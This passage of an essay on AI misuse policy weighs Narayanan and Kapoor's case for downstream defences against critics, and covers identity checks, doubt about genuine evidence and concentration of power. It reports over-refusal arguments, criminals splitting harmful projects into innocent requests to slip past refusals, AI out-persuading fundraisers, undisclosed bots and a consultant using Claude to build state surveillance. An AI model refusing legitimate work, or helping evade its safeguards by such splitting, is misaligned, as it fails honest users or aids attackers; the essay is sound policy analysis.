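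Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful, because that depends on context it doesn't have. Making models refuse more requests would therefore block honest users without stopping criminals, who can split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. An email filter or a browser that blocks fake websites works whether a person or an AI wrote the scam. To prevent biological weapons, they would focus on checking people who order materials.

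They also argue that AI helps defenders, because a system's owners can use AI to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. If developers made models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose that help while determined attackers trained their own models. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands would also create single points of failure, because a flaw in one widely used model would affect everything built on it.

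In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition won't be smooth by default. A company may take years to adopt a new technology, but an attacker can use it without waiting for institutional approval. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They still prefer to spend money on protecting these places, because restrictions on models would delay the danger by only a few months.

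Their critics doubt that ordinary defences will be enough for long. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by forecasters who expect AI to far surpass human abilities within years, accepts that such defences are valuable early on. But it compares relying on them later to using a good password against a national intelligence service. The forecasters worry mainly about AI systems that act against everyone's wishes, but the comparison would also apply to misuse if an ordinary criminal could rent AI that capable.

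They also reject the claim that some dangers are too speculative to guide policy. They point out that in early 2020 many people dismissed the risk of a Covid-19 pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) takes a similar position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He praises the original essay but asks what happens if it is wrong. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he thinks AI's risks justify extraordinary regulation because those risks can surprise even the developers.

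Recent evidence counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the charity experiment described earlier, AI added three times as much to the average gift as professional fundraisers did. Giving away a few pence is a very mild case of acting against one's interests, but the result suggests that human skill is not the upper limit on persuasion.

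Both sides want stronger defences, but they disagree about whether those defences can replace limits on the models. The case for relying on downstream defences is strong for fraud but weaker for biological weapons. When Amodei wrote in January 2026, American federal law did not require companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders. He considers such screening an addition to safeguards on models, not a substitute.

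### Proving who you are

Defences used by the targets of AI misuse can burden honest people as well as attackers. If strangers can easily pretend to be someone else, or to be many people, banks, employers and websites have reason to demand more proof of identity from everyone.

AI companies already check who their users are before giving them access to certain biology and hacking capabilities, and North Korean workers with false identities have shown employers why a video interview may not be enough to confirm someone's identity. Routine checks in ordinary life, for example before someone can join a local discussion group or phone a relative's doctor, are still a prediction.

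Even a short security check takes a lot of time in total when everyone has to go through it. Suppose one call in 10,000 to a bank is fraudulent, and a new check takes each caller two minutes. Honest customers would spend about 333 hours on checks for every fraudulent call. This may be worthwhile if the fraud would have emptied someone's savings, but not if it would have cost $20.

Websites can reduce the loss of privacy by asking users for less information. To check whether 500 comments come from 500 people, a forum doesn't need their names, only proof that each person has one account. A limit of one account per person would have seriously hindered the network of 686 accounts on X. It would have done less against the operator in Gaibandha, who needed only a few video channels. Requiring real names would go further, but it would also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such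 as someone hiding from a violent partner.

### Doubting genuine evidence

People may also stop believing things that are true. Suppose 1,000 recordings seem to show officials taking bribes, and 10 of them are fake. Someone who sees one can be 99% confident that it is real. If forgers then add 980 more fakes that look just as real, that confidence falls to 50%. Each of the 990 genuine recordings is now much weaker evidence, and a guilty official can plausibly call it a forgery.

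The experiments on voice cloning and the undisclosed bots on Reddit showed that people often fail to recognise fakes, but didn't measure whether people had begun to reject genuine material. Narayanan and Kapoor list the erosion of social trust and the pollution of public information among the risks they take most seriously. They say AI may worsen these risks, but they haven't measured the effect. Given what people can now fake, it is reasonable to predict that trust in genuine evidence will fall, but researchers still need to test this directly.

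Warnings about AI fakes could make people more likely to distrust genuine messages, even when the warnings protect them from fake ones. A mother who has learned to hang up on any caller who claims to be her son in trouble will avoid scams that clone his voice, but she will also hang up on her son if he really calls for help.

### Surveillance and power in fewer hands

Governments have often responded to new dangers by seeking more control, so pressure for it is predictable, but the controls don't always last. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how terrorist attacks with dynamite encouraged the growth of FBI surveillance. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted the export of encryption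 software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

The American order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models already shows similar pressure on AI. That month, Amodei called AI models "tools of global and national strategic consequence", largely because of what a new model could do in hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan, like Toner, expect lasting restrictions to become increasingly demanding, and they think governments might end up controlling which research people may publish. This is a forecast, as is the kind of universal monitoring Bostrom describes.

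Concentrating the strongest AI in a few companies and governments reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but increases what each of them could do. In the formula for rare disasters, $N$ is smaller but $p$ is still above zero, and a single failure may do much more harm. Amodei worries more about powerful actors using AI to seize or keep power than about lone attackers. He argues that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that some of those people refuse. A government with enough AI would no longer need people to carry out its orders.

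The shortage of willing helpers has protected citizens from governments as well as from criminals. With Claude's help, one consultant built a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The case shows that AI can already replace some of the skilled staff such a project would need, though it is not evidence that AI can replace the police officers who make the arrests.

Bostrom worries that the world will build its defences too late. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that it may build the wrong ones, because governments that fail to invest in protecting hospitals, schools and other weak targets may later feel forced to adopt controls that are more burdensome and less effective.
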